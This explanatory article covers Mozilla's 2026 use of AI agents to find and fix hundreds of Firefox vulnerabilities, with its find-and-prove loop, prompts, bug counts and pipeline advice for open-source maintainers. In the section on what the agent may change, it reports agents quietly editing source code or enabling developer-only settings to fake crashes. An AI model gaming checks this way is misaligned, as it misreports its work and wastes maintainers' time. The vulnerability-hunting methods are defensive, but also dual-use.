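# Mozilla's advice to open-source projects on finding and fixing their own security flaws with AI

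## What Mozilla advised, and the work behind it

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Each project has maintainers, who look after it and decide what goes into it, and many of them are unpaid. Some bugs in their code are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to do harm, such as taking over the computer of someone who opens a web page. In the first months of 2026, AI models became very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, used these models to find and fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in its own code.

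On 7 May 2026 Mozilla published *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* on Mozilla Hacks, its blog for developers. The post is by Brian Grinstead, a distinguished engineer on Firefox, Christian Holler, a Firefox tech lead, and Frederik Braun, who manages the Firefox application security team. Most of it describes how they did this work, and the rest is brief advice to other projects. Grinstead, Holler and Braun write that anyone who builds software can use AI models to find bugs in it today, and should start now. They don't limit this to browser makers or to companies with a security team. Most open-source projects are very different from Mozilla, though, so anyone who wants to follow the advice needs to know about the work behind it.

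### How Mozilla looked for bugs before 2026

Mozilla's main automated method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Many memory errors do damage without any visible failure, so engineers usually fuzz a build with a sanitizer turned on. This build option stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. The most important sanitizer for Firefox is AddressSanitizer, which catches errors such as "use-after-free", where a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back. An attacker who fills that memory before the program uses it again may be able to steer what the program does next.

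Fuzzing reaches some parts of a browser much better than others. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the best human researchers find what fuzzers miss mainly by reasoning through the source code. There are few such researchers, and the work is slow.

Mozilla had also tried language models. In early experiments, it had GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and point out vulnerabilities. The results showed some promise, but too many of the reported vulnerabilities were false positives. Open-source maintainers were getting similar AI-generated reports from strangers. A plausible but wrong report takes a minute to generate and can take a maintainer hours to disprove, so many maintainers had come to regard AI bug reports as slop.

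The engineers say this changed within a few months because the models got more capable and Mozilla got better at building the software around them. An agent is an AI model that can act in steps (open a file, run a program, look at the result, try something else). A harness is the software that gives an agent its code, tools and instructions, and checks what it produces. Mozilla's harness has the agent write and run a test case, which is a small input or program that makes a suspected bug happen on demand. The harness discards any suspected bug that the agent can't reproduce.

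### From February to May 2026

The work on Firefox began at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In late 2025, the company noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 could do nearly everything in CyberGym, a benchmark of whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Its researchers then built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. But descriptions of those bugs may have been in its training data, so the researchers turned to the current version of Firefox, where any bug it found would have to be new.

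They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs code sent by websites. After twenty minutes Claude reported a use-after-free. Three Anthropic researchers checked it before they filed it with Mozilla, with a proposed fix. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and, after some discussion, encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Over two weeks Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports.

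Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, published in March, reported 22 CVEs from this work, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Some of the less serious findings were bugs that fuzzing also tends to find, but others were logic errors that fuzzers had never uncovered, even though people had been fuzzing and reviewing Firefox for decades. Mozilla admitted that scepticism about AI bug reports was fair, but said that these were different because each came with a minimal test case, which let its engineers confirm the bug quickly. Fixing the bugs still took unusual effort. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Grinstead described it as a sort of incident response, with several engineering teams brought in to check findings and write patches. Most of the fixes went out with Firefox 148 on 24 February.

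Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. The company started small, using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for a difficult class of bugs, those that let an attacker escape the browser sandbox. The sandbox separates the part of Firefox that handles web pages from the rest of the computer. By mid-April, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) had reported dozens of vulnerabilities beyond those Anthropic had sent.

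The work then moved to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited it to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this was largely because the model could turn the vulnerabilities it found into complete working attacks.

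Mozilla had access to an early version of Mythos Preview and used it in its existing harness. On 21 April it released Firefox 150, and Holley announced that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Mozilla published the post with its advice sixteen days later.

### Counting the bugs

Several numbers for the same work went around that spring, and they are easy to mix up. The largest is 423, the number of security bugs that Mozilla fixed in all its April releases, from every source. Mozilla breaks it down like this:

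| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, with the fix in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Other finds inside Mozilla | 111 |
| Total | 423 |

About a third of the 111 flaws were also found with Mythos Preview, but were fixed in releases other than Firefox 150. Another third were found with the same system running other models, and the rest with fuzzing and other older techniques.

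Willison (2026), in a blog entry with the same title as Mozilla's post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, copied out the monthly figures from the post's chart. In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, which add up to 258 for the year. In 2026 it fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, so it fixed far more in April alone than in all of 2025.

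The chart shows when fixes shipped, and a first scan with a much better model collects bugs that had been piling up for years (two of the examples Mozilla published were 15 and 20 years old), so 423 shouldn't be read as a new monthly rate. It's also unclear how much of the jump was due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla was enlarging and tuning its own system during the same weeks, and the engineers published no comparison in which two models searched the same files under the same conditions. Grinstead seems to resist giving the model all the credit. *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, an interview with him in Lenny's Newsletter, describes the model in its summary as "only half the story". How much the model contributed is one of the more important open questions for a project that can't get a restricted model.

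The figure of 271 is also hard to check against Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150, which lists only 43 CVEs (Mozilla, 2026). Three of these are bundles of 154, 55 and 107 memory bugs that Mozilla's own staff found. The bundles hold 316 bugs in total, 45 more than the 271, because they also include bugs that Mozilla's security team found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models. Three other CVEs credit Anthropic's researchers by name, but they date from the earlier collaboration and are not part of the 271.

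Mozilla has since stopped bundling these bugs and now publishes a separate advisory for each one, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), dated 2 November. The newsletter also warns anyone comparing projects by their CVE counts that vendors don't have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they discover themselves, so a low count may only mean that a vendor doesn't disclose them.

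### What "high severity" means

Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. The 180 rated high amount to a good deal less than 180 ways to break into a computer through Firefox.

Mozilla rates a bug high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A bug that would otherwise be high is rated moderate if the victim has to take unusual and complicated steps. A low bug is an annoyance, like a crash that does no damage. A critical bug differs from a high one only in that it is already public or attackers are known to be using it.

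Mozilla rates a bug's severity by its symptoms. A bug gets a high rating if AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds read or write. Mozilla generally doesn't try to build an attack to test whether the bug is exploitable, and instead assumes that somebody could exploit it given enough effort. Its engineers reason that a failed attempt might lead them to dismiss a bug that a better attacker could use, and that the time is better spent finding and fixing more bugs.

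Even a usable high-severity bug is rarely enough for an attacker on its own. Firefox runs each site in a sandboxed process, so an attacker who takes over that process still needs a second bug to get out of it, and often more after that. Several of the bugs Mozilla made public are sandbox escapes, which are useful only to an attacker who has already broken into the sandboxed process some other way.

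Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for the vulnerabilities they had reported to Mozilla. An exploit is code that uses a bug to do something the attacker wants. After several hundred attempts and about $4,000 of model use, it succeeded with two of the vulnerabilities. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other defences. That was in March, and the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. In May Cheng and colleagues called Mythos Preview a step change in exploit writing. So Mozilla's habit of assuming the worst about a memory bug looks more sensible now than it did when writing an exploit took an expert weeks.

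### The advice

The engineers state four pieces of advice outright, all in the closing part of Mozilla's post:

- Start now. They say flatly that a project that does so will find bugs.
- Begin with very simple prompts. Mozilla's first ones were close to examples that others had already published. After months of tuning, the core instruction was still that there is a bug in this part of the code, and the agent should find it and build a test case.
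- Observe and iterate. At first Mozilla's engineers watched the agent work, live in a terminal, and adjusted the prompts and the logic as they went. They ran many agents at once only when that was going well.
- Expect to swap models. A project that has a working set-up can drop in a better model when one comes out, and in Mozilla's experience every part of the process then improves, from spotting the bug to explaining it.

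Four more pieces are only implied. The engineers describe what they did and how it paid off, and a reader can draw the lesson:

- Demand a test case, from an agent and from people. Reproducible tests are what made Anthropic's reports believable, and Mozilla calls the ability to create and run them the key feature of a harness. It has since applied the same standard to outsiders. In a 2026 update to its bug bounty, the scheme under which it pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities, Mozilla made a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment.
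- Build the pipeline early. The pipeline is the whole chain from choosing what to scan to shipping the fix, and the harness is one link in it. Mozilla had its pipeline running on publicly available models before Mythos Preview arrived, and credits this for its quick start with the new one.
- Plan for repair. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Holley was blunter in Mozilla's April announcement, where he warned teams that they may have to "reprioritize everything else".
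- Remove whole classes of bugs where possible. Researchers had several times escaped the Firefox sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Instead of patching each case, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser by default. When the engineers later read the harness's logs, they saw the agents try this route many times and fail.

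The last item is the only one that has little to do with AI, and I'd be tempted to rank it higher than the engineers do

, since a single change of design disposed of bugs that nobody then had to find, report or patch.

Mozilla's advice to "start now" rests on an argument Holley made in April. Attackers need only one bug and can put months of expert work into finding it, while defenders have to find them all, which they could never do while discovery depended on scarce experts. If machines can find everything that experts can, discovery becomes easy for both sides and the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla had seen no type of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and none that was beyond an elite human researcher. Holley concluded that the supply of bugs is finite and that defenders can find them all.

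Firefox's experience supports the first half of this argument well, but the second half is a forecast. In May the engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and in November Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix more. Holley also said the argument depends on people being able to understand the code, and AI-written code could grow beyond what they can understand. Making flaws easier to find helps anyone who looks for them, so a small project that never scans its own code leaves its flaws for others to find.

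Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, was more guarded about the models themselves. In a mid-2026 talk, whose abstract appears in Pass the SALT's *Firefox & security LLM* (2026), he argued that language models can speed up some security work, but that engineers have to ground them, review their output and fit them carefully into existing practice. This is compatible with the advice in the May post, but more qualified than "start now".

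### What the engineers left out

Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, but it released twelve early so that other developers could judge their quality. One describes a bug that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a tiny web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit field in the layout code. The twelve reports are good evidence that the models can find subtle bugs, but weaker evidence of what they typically find, since Mozilla picked them and calls the selection "somewhat arbitrary".

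Mozilla was much less open about its methods and costs. The engineers summarise the central instruction but don't publish their full prompts or the harness code. They don't say what the model cost, or the machines it ran on. They mention long days and more than 100 code contributors but don't count staff hours. They also don't say how many runs found nothing, or how many suspected bugs the harness discarded for each one it kept. Without those numbers, another project can't estimate its own costs from Mozilla's results.

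In a discussion that freddyb opened on a programmers' forum, titled *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, one commenter wished that Mozilla would publish its prompts, since it had used other models too and people could use the prompts immediately. Another replied that most projects hardly need them, because they can ask a model to review the project starting from one file and list candidate flaws, then ask it to validate each one and produce a proof. This commenter thought it was hard not to find something this way with Claude Opus. The first commenter agreed but still wanted to see what Mozilla had used.

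Mozilla also gives no advice specific to small projects. Its engineers say a harness may be reusable across projects, but a pipeline has to fit each project's code, tools and habits. They built their pipeline on existing fuzzing systems, working with the Firefox engineers who were receiving the bugs. A maintainer working alone has to do the work of both groups, and may have no fuzzing systems to build on.

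## Asking a model to find a bug and prove it

Mozilla's engineers call the core of their method the inner loop. They tell the model that a piece of code contains a bug, then have it find the bug and build a test case. One pass requires one agent, one file and a way to run the program, so this is the easiest part of the method for a lone maintainer to copy.

### The loop, step by step

Grinstead walked through the loop in an interview that Vo (2026), in *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos*, wrote up. A run goes roughly like this:

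1. The harness picks a target, usually one source file. Mozilla has a model rank the files beforehand, so that runs start where a bug seems most likely.
2. The prompt tells the agent that this file contains a security bug and that its job is to find evidence for it.
3. The agent reads the file and traces how a web page could get the browser to run the risky parts.
4. It forms a hypothesis. For example (this one is invented), a function might hold on to an object while it calls a script, and the script could delete the object in the meantime.
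5. It writes a test case, which for Firefox is usually an HTML page meant to make exactly that happen.
6. A tool opens the page in a Firefox build with AddressSanitizer turned on and returns the result to the agent.
7. If Firefox crashes, the harness keeps the page as proof. If it doesn't, the agent revises the test or the idea and tries again, or drops the idea and looks for another.

The last step can take many attempts. One of the bugs Mozilla found this way had been in the code for the HTML "legend" element, which puts a caption on a group of form fields, for 15 years. To trigger it, a page had to combine a limit on how deeply function calls can nest, properties that a script had attached to page elements, and the browser's clean-up of unused objects. The agent's first thirteen tests failed to trigger the bug, and the fourteenth crashed the browser.

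An agent can keep going like this only if it has a tool that reliably shows whether each attempt worked. Ben Asher and colleagues call such a tool a "task verifier" and say that Claude works best when it has one. For Firefox, the verifier is the sanitizer build, which Mozilla already had from years of fuzzing.

The verifier needs an exact definition of failure. Mozilla has published its own in *fx-audit-mcp*, a package of tools that lets an agent run test cases in Firefox. For the JavaScript engine, a test counts as a crash if the operating system killed the program, or if AddressSanitizer or its sibling UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer printed a report. Ordinary JavaScript errors don't count, because otherwise the agent could "find" a bug just by making a typing mistake in the test. For the whole browser, the tool also ignores a list of known crashes and hangs, such as common hangs when Firefox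 shuts down.

### The prompts

Mozilla's first prompts resembled published ones. Two descriptions from the weeks before its post show this kind of prompt. Both are about work by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues.

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026) describes a short script that goes through a project's source files and gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same prompt for each. According to the prompt, the user is competing in a "capture the flag" contest, where players break into deliberately flawed programs. The prompt names a file to start with and asks for an exploitable vulnerability and a written report. Each report then goes to a fresh run, as if a stranger had sent it in, with a request to verify that the bug is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of the two steps together at almost 100% and thinks anyone could write the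 scripts in fifteen minutes. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) reproduces a nearly identical version that offers the file as a hint and asks for only the most serious bug.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Claude reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and adds debugging code where that helps. It then either reports that there is no bug or provides a bug report with a working demonstration and steps to reproduce it. Anthropic gives the report to another agent and asks, "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" This check is mainly meant to filter out bugs that are real but trivial, such as those that would affect one user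 in a million under odd conditions.

These prompts contain no security expertise, so a maintainer who has never done security work can write one as well as anyone. They don't list types of bugs to look for or explain how the program works. Ptacek had expected an agent for this work to need code indexers, fuzzers and other special tools, and was struck that Carlini used none of them.

Telling the model that a file has a bug, or that it is in a contest where there is always a bug to find, probably helps because it keeps the model from skimming the file and calling it safe. But for most files the claim is false or unverified, and a model told to find a bug may well invent one. A harness that accepted written reports as proof would collect many invented bugs, so the prompt is only safe to use if the agent must also produce a test that fails.

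### Why the agent has to run the test

Mozilla's early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't require the models to prove the bugs they reported. The models only read the code, which can lead to false positives. Suppose a model finds a function that copies text into a buffer without checking its length. This looks like a vulnerability, but a check three files away may already cut the text short. A model that only reads the code has to find that check and interpret it correctly. If an agent tests the suspected bug by running the program, the check runs too, and the program doesn't crash.

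The early trials are limited evidence that running tests helps, because the models changed too. Carlini tried to repeat his Linux results with models that were six and eight months old, and Lynch reports that they found only a small fraction of what Claude Opus 4.6 had. The early trials used GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, which were older still. Mozilla hasn't published a trial in which a 2026 model only reads the code, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from running tests and how much from the newer models.

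The better argument is arithmetic, which an invented example can illustrate. A model searches a project and flags 1,000 possible bugs, of which 50 are real. In one version of the harness, the model rereads each one and passes on those it still classifies as real. In the other, it passes on only those for which it can make the program fail.

| What the harness demands | Real bugs passed on | False alarms passed on | Share correct | Real bugs lost |
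|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second reading | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| A reproduced failure | 30 | 5 | 86% | 20 |

The second reading is better than the 17% makes it look, since it keeps four in five of the real bugs and rejects four in five of the false suspicions. But there are nineteen false suspicions for each real bug, so the false ones that get through still far outnumber the real ones. To match the 86% while keeping its 40 real bugs, the model would have to reject more than 99% of the false suspicions by reading alone.

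If each report takes a maintainer two hours to check, the second reading creates 460 hours of work, or eleven and a half hours for every real bug. Demanding a reproduced failure creates 70 hours, or a little over two hours for every real bug. A volunteer might manage 70 hours over a few months, but will probably never manage 460.

Carlini and colleagues say that Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs they sent it from their work with Claude Opus 4.6, and that they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. Grinstead said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total, in work that had by then led to hundreds of fixes.

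"Confirmed" here means that the program really does fail, not that the failure is a vulnerability. Axios reported that only 22 of the 112 became CVEs, so a lot of sorting remains after the tests confirm the failures. Carlini had the same problem with Linux. He told a conference that he had several hundred unreported crashes because he hadn't had time to check them and didn't want to send the kernel's maintainers slop.

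The last column of the table shows how many real bugs are lost. In the example, demanding a reproduced failure loses 20 of the 50, twice as many as the second reading does. Some of these bugs may be hard to trigger, and the agent may have run out of ideas or time on others. In practice, a project can't see this loss because nobody learns which of the discarded suspicions were right. Accepting it still makes sense for a project with few people, because a report doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to check it. The maintainer can also keep the discarded suspicions in a private file and give them to a better model later.

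### A table with too many rows

This kind of search can find bugs like the one involving a table with more than 65,535 rows, one of the twelve bugs Mozilla made public early.

In HTML, the "rowspan" attribute sets how many rows a table cell covers. According to a very old discussion on Mozilla Bugzilla, the project's bug tracker, Firefox once stored this number in a 13-bit field and therefore capped it at 8,190. One developer suggested taking three more bits from the neighbouring field for column spans. By 2012, according to a comment on WebKit Bugzilla, the tracker for the engine behind Safari, Firefox's cap was 65,534, just below the largest number that fits in 16 bits. The HTML standard, as quoted in another WebKit Bugzilla report, now sets the same limit. If a page sets rowspan to 70,000, Firefox reduces the number before storing it.

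The cap doesn't prevent the problem when rowspan=0, which the standard defines as making the cell cover all the remaining rows in its part of the table. Zero is below the cap, but the cell's real height depends on how many rows there are, and a script can keep adding them. Once the height exceeds 65,535, it no longer fits in the 16-bit field, which keeps only the lowest 16 bits of a number, so 65,536 becomes 0 and 65,540 becomes 4. Firefox then lays out the table using a completely wrong height for the cell. This is dangerous because a program that has the wrong size for something may read or write memory that belongs to something else.

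Mozilla says that fuzzers missed this bug for years but doesn't say why. An older report on Mozilla Bugzilla shows that they had reached the function that works out how many rows a cell covers, because a page from a fuzzer set off an internal alarm there about a "bogus row index". The most likely explanation is that the bug needs two unusual things at once, a zero in the right place and tens of thousands of rows. Fuzzers work by trying huge numbers of inputs quickly, which favours small pages. Many also keep an input if it makes the program run new code, but a table with 60,000 rows runs the same code as one with 600, so nothing marks the larger table as progress. A model can read the code to find how wide the field is and where the cap applies, then look for a way around the cap. A few lines of script can then add the rows.

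Carlini and colleagues describe a very similar bug in FFmpeg. Its decoder for H.264 video divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table's entries have 16 bits, but the slice counter has 32. The decoder first fills the table with the value 65,535, which means "no slice". This works for ordinary video, which uses only a few slices per frame. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, slice number 65,535 looks the same as "no slice", so the decoder treats a block beyond the edge of the picture as a real neighbour and writes outside its memory. The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, though FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues don't think it would be easy to turn into an attack, and they didn't rate it critical.

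Any C or C++ project that stores counts in small fields could have bugs of this kind, and a maintainer could reasonably start with the files that contain those fields.

### What the agent may change

Sandbox escapes need an extra rule. They start from a sandboxed process that the attacker already controls, so the agent would normally have to find another bug to gain that control before it could test an escape. Mozilla instead lets the agent edit Firefox's source code, as long as the edited code runs only inside the sandboxed process. The agent must leave the parent process unchanged, since that process has more privileges and is what the attacker is trying to reach. Mozilla's bug bounty has similar rules for people.

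One of the released bugs shows why the edits are useful. The sandboxed process can send numbers to the parent, including a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Many bit patterns represent NaN, and the JavaScript engine uses some of them internally to mark pointers to objects. A hijacked process could send a NaN whose bits the parent would mistake for a pointer to an object created by the attacker. Ordinary web content shouldn't be able to send such a value, but the agent could edit the sandboxed process's code to send it and watch what happened in the parent.

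Without the rule, an agent could remove a check in the parent process and then "escape" through the hole. Grinstead told Vo that agents had quietly changed the source code to create a vulnerability, or switched on settings that only developers use, in order to get their crash. The test then fails as it should, but the failure isn't evidence of a flaw in the Firefox that people have installed. In most of the false positives that Grinstead mentioned to Help Net Security, the agent had turned on a testing preference or called a private function to trigger the problem.

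Mozilla uses a verifier agent to check each successful test for changed source code, unrealistic settings and wrong assumptions. When a false positive still gets through, the engineers adjust the harness to prevent similar ones. Running the test again on a clean copy of the program with its default settings is simpler and catches many of the same problems. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with their first Firefox bug, which they reproduced in a separate virtual machine with the latest release.

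Other projects need their own version of Mozilla's rule, based on what an attacker controls. For a library that reads image files, the attacker controls the image but usually not the program that calls the library. An agent that calls an internal function directly with a negative size may produce a genuine AddressSanitizer report and a convincing test, but if no real caller can pass a negative size, the finding is a false positive. It helps to require every test to start from something an outsider can supply, such as a file, a network message or a web request.

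### Bugs that don't crash anything

AddressSanitizer makes the loop look easier than it is for most software. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. Much of the published record therefore covers the kind of bug this loop handles best, and a project with other kinds shouldn't expect the same results from the same set-up. Vo also says that most teams don't have a crash signal as clear as Mozilla's.

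The biggest gap is permission and logic errors. If a web application lets one customer open another customer's invoices, the server sends a normal page with the wrong data, and there is no crash for a sanitizer to detect. Even in Firefox, some of the bugs were like this. In one, a hijacked sandboxed process could send any wallpaper image to the parent process to decode. That is harmless unless the image decoder also has a bug, so there was no crash to look for. Mozilla says the model had to reason about how far the parent should trust what it receives, which is hard to automate.

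For such bugs, the project has to define what counts as failure. AI Engineer (2026), in material on building practice environments for security agents, describes matching the check to the kind of bug. A crash is enough for some exercises, while others require the agent to capture a "flag", a secret it should have no way to get. A maintainer can put a random string in one test account's private data, give the agent the password to a different account, and accept a finding only if the agent returns the string. The same check works for SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query. According to Ptacek, Carlini's scripts found a SQL injection bug in Ghost, a popular publishing system, so simple prompts can find more than memory errors. Anthropic used a comparable check when it had Claude write exploits for the Firefox bugs, requiring Claude to read and write a file on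 the target machine.

Another substitute is the assertion, a line of code that stops the program if something that must always be true isn't. The "bogus row index" alarm in Firefox's table code was one. Assertions turn a silent logic error into a crash that the harness can detect, and they remain useful to people and fuzzers afterwards. Where two programs do the same job, such as parsing the same file format, the agent can also look for an input that produces different results. A difference means that at least one program is probably wrong, though somebody still has to work out which one and whether the error matters for security.

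A related problem is that AddressSanitizer has little to catch in Python, Java, Go and most Rust code, because these memory-safe languages check memory use automatically. Some memory errors are still possible, because the languages let programmers bypass these protections. Rust has blocks that the programmer marks as "unsafe", and Java and Python can call code in C. Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such unsafe operation in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart. The error let someone inside one virtual machine write into the host's memory. A Rust project can therefore aim the ordinary loop at its unsafe blocks and use the other checks for the rest of its code.

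Some bugs crash the program only occasionally. In a race condition, two parts of a program use the same data at the same time, and the result depends on which gets there first. If a correct test triggers the crash once in 100 runs, a harness that runs it only once will almost certainly discard a real bug, but 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. ThreadSanitizer, a relative of AddressSanitizer, can also help because it reports unsafe sharing of memory even when nothing visibly goes wrong. An agent can sometimes make the crash more likely, too. For one of the Firefox bugs, it gave a networking feature thousands of certificate fingerprints, so that copying them took longer and left more time for another part of the program to interfere.

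Agents have also found ways to simulate test conditions they don't have. One Firefox test needed a malicious DNS server (DNS servers translate web addresses into numbers), and the agent simulated it by intercepting Firefox's calls to look up addresses. Another needed a person to pick a colour in a dialog box, so the agent changed the colour picker to pick one automatically. Bugs that appear only on a particular graphics card or embedded board are harder to test. An emulator may work, but otherwise someone who owns the device has to run the test by hand, which slows the loop.

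### Practising on old bugs

A maintainer who gets no results from a first run can't tell whether the code is clean or the harness is broken. The maintainer can find out by trying the harness on a bug that the project has already fixed. They check out the version from just before the fix, name the file, and give the agent the usual prompt. If the harness works, the agent should produce a test that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

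Anthropic's work on Firefox began with the same kind of test. A small project can use this warm-up to find faults in its set-up. For example, the sanitizer may be turned off in the build, the agent may lack permission to run the program, or the tool may cut off the crash report before the agent can read it. A project with no CVEs can use an ordinary crash from its bug tracker.

If a model is tested on an old bug, the answer may be in its training data, because an open-source project's fix is public and the discussion and CVE entry usually are too. Anthropic moved from old Firefox CVEs to new bugs for this reason, and Carlini and colleagues later gave the same reason for testing Mythos Preview mainly on previously undiscovered bugs. The agent can also look up the answer if it has internet access or if the project's later history is still on the machine.

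A maintainer can reduce the problem by deleting the later history, cutting off the network, and choosing a bug that became public after the model's training data ends. Planting a new bug by hand also works, although planted bugs tend to be easier to spot than ones that survived years of review. Even then, a failure is more informative than a success. If the agent can't reproduce a simple bug that it may have read about, something in the harness probably needs fixing. If it can, the maintainer knows the tools work and can move on to the current version of the code, where the model has no old answer to remember.

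## Turning single runs into a pipeline

A successful run of the find-and-prove loop produces a test case, but users are no safer until someone has checked whether the bug is new, fixed it and shipped the fix. Mozilla's engineers call a system for finding bugs "necessary but not sufficient". Their pipeline also has to cover what to look for, where to look and what to do with the results. Most of its stages deal with the results.

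### From one terminal to many machines

Mozilla's engineers watched their first runs in a terminal and adjusted the harness as they went. They had to do this before scaling up, because a mistake repeated on 500 machines would ruin every run. For example, an agent that can't start Firefox may read code for an hour and report nothing, which looks the same as the result for a clean file. An agent that has switched on a testing preference may report a crash that looks serious but depends on that preference. An engineer watching the steps can spot either problem within minutes, but may never notice it from the final output alone.

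Once the watched runs were working well, Mozilla ran many jobs in parallel, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Each job had one target file and wrote its findings to a "bucket", a shared storage folder in the cloud. Grinstead told Help Net Security that every machine had a local copy of the Firefox code but could not publish the agent's changes to it. Mozilla destroyed each machine after its analysis.

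Fresh machines are useful because the agents edit source code. If two agents shared a copy, one could "find" a bug that the other had just created. Separate jobs are also easy to restart if one fails, and the list of target files also serves as a record of what Mozilla has scanned.

However, anything a job doesn't save disappears with its machine. A project copying this set-up should save at least the test case, the crash report, the exact version of the source code and the agent's log. It should also distinguish jobs that finished without finding anything from jobs that failed partway through. Otherwise, a file will appear to have no bugs even though the job didn't finish checking it. Logs remain useful after people stop watching the runs. Mozilla's engineers noticed the agents' failed attempts on the frozen prototypes while reading theirs.

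### Choosing targets

This stage starts with the whole codebase and produces a list of files or functions, along with the kind of bug to look for in each. In May Mozilla was making this list with "a mix of human judgement and automated signals". The engineers don't say what the signals were, though Grinstead has described having a model rank the files. A project could also count past security fixes in each file, check how much of each file the tests miss, or prioritize code that handles untrusted data.

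Mozilla's decision to start its experiments with sandbox escapes is a good example of human judgement. Fuzzers are bad at finding them, so a model could contribute more there than in code that fuzzers had already tested for years.

Files that nobody thinks of as dangerous can be left off the list, and old code that few people touch is especially easy to forget. One of the bugs Mozilla made public had been in the code for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents, for 20 years, and it was one of several high-severity bugs there. Doing a few runs on randomly chosen files guards against this. It also tests the ranking, because if random files yield as many bugs as the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping.

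Some bugs involve more than one file. The "legend" bug depended on distant parts of the browser, so an agent has to be able to start from its target file and read the rest of the code. As a result, jobs that start in different files can find the same bug.

### Three crashes, one bug

The next stage should turn confirmed test cases into a list of separate, new bugs. Mozilla's engineers say they remove duplicates of known issues but don't explain how. Removing duplicates is harder than it sounds, as an invented example shows.

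Suppose a small image library has a function called new_image, which reserves memory for a picture. It multiplies width by height by four bytes per pixel and stores the result in a 32-bit number, which can't hold more than about 4.29 billion. A malicious file lists its width as 65,536 pixels and its height as 16,385. That image needs 4,295,229,440 bytes, which exceeds the limit, so the stored result wraps around to 262,144. The library then reserves only enough memory for the first row of pixels but proceeds as if it had room for all 16,385 rows.

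Three jobs run into this from three different files:

| Target file | What AddressSanitizer reports | Where the program fails |
|---|---|---|
| png.c | A write just past the end of a buffer | png_store_row |
| bmp.c | A write to an invalid address | bmp_store_row |
| export.c | A read just past the end of a buffer | export_row |

The second report looks different because BMP files usually store the bottom row first, so the first write lands about four gigabytes past the buffer. The third comes from a file with a header and no pixels. The library fails to reject this file and then tries to save it in another format.

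Fixing one bug and then rerunning all three tests is a more reliable way to tell whether the crashes share a cause than the common shortcut of grouping them by the function in which the program failed. Here, that shortcut would give three bugs and perhaps three patches, none of them in new_image, where the mistake is. If a size check in new_image stops all three crashes, they had one cause. If the check goes in png.c instead, the other two tests still fail, which is a strong hint that the patch is in the wrong place.

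Running the tests again also catches the opposite error, which is mistaking two bugs for one. Two separate bugs may crash in the same function because both pass bad data to it. A maintainer who groups reports by function would close both after one fix, leaving the second bug in the program. This is worse than the time wasted by counting one bug twice, because users remain exposed to the unfixed bug.

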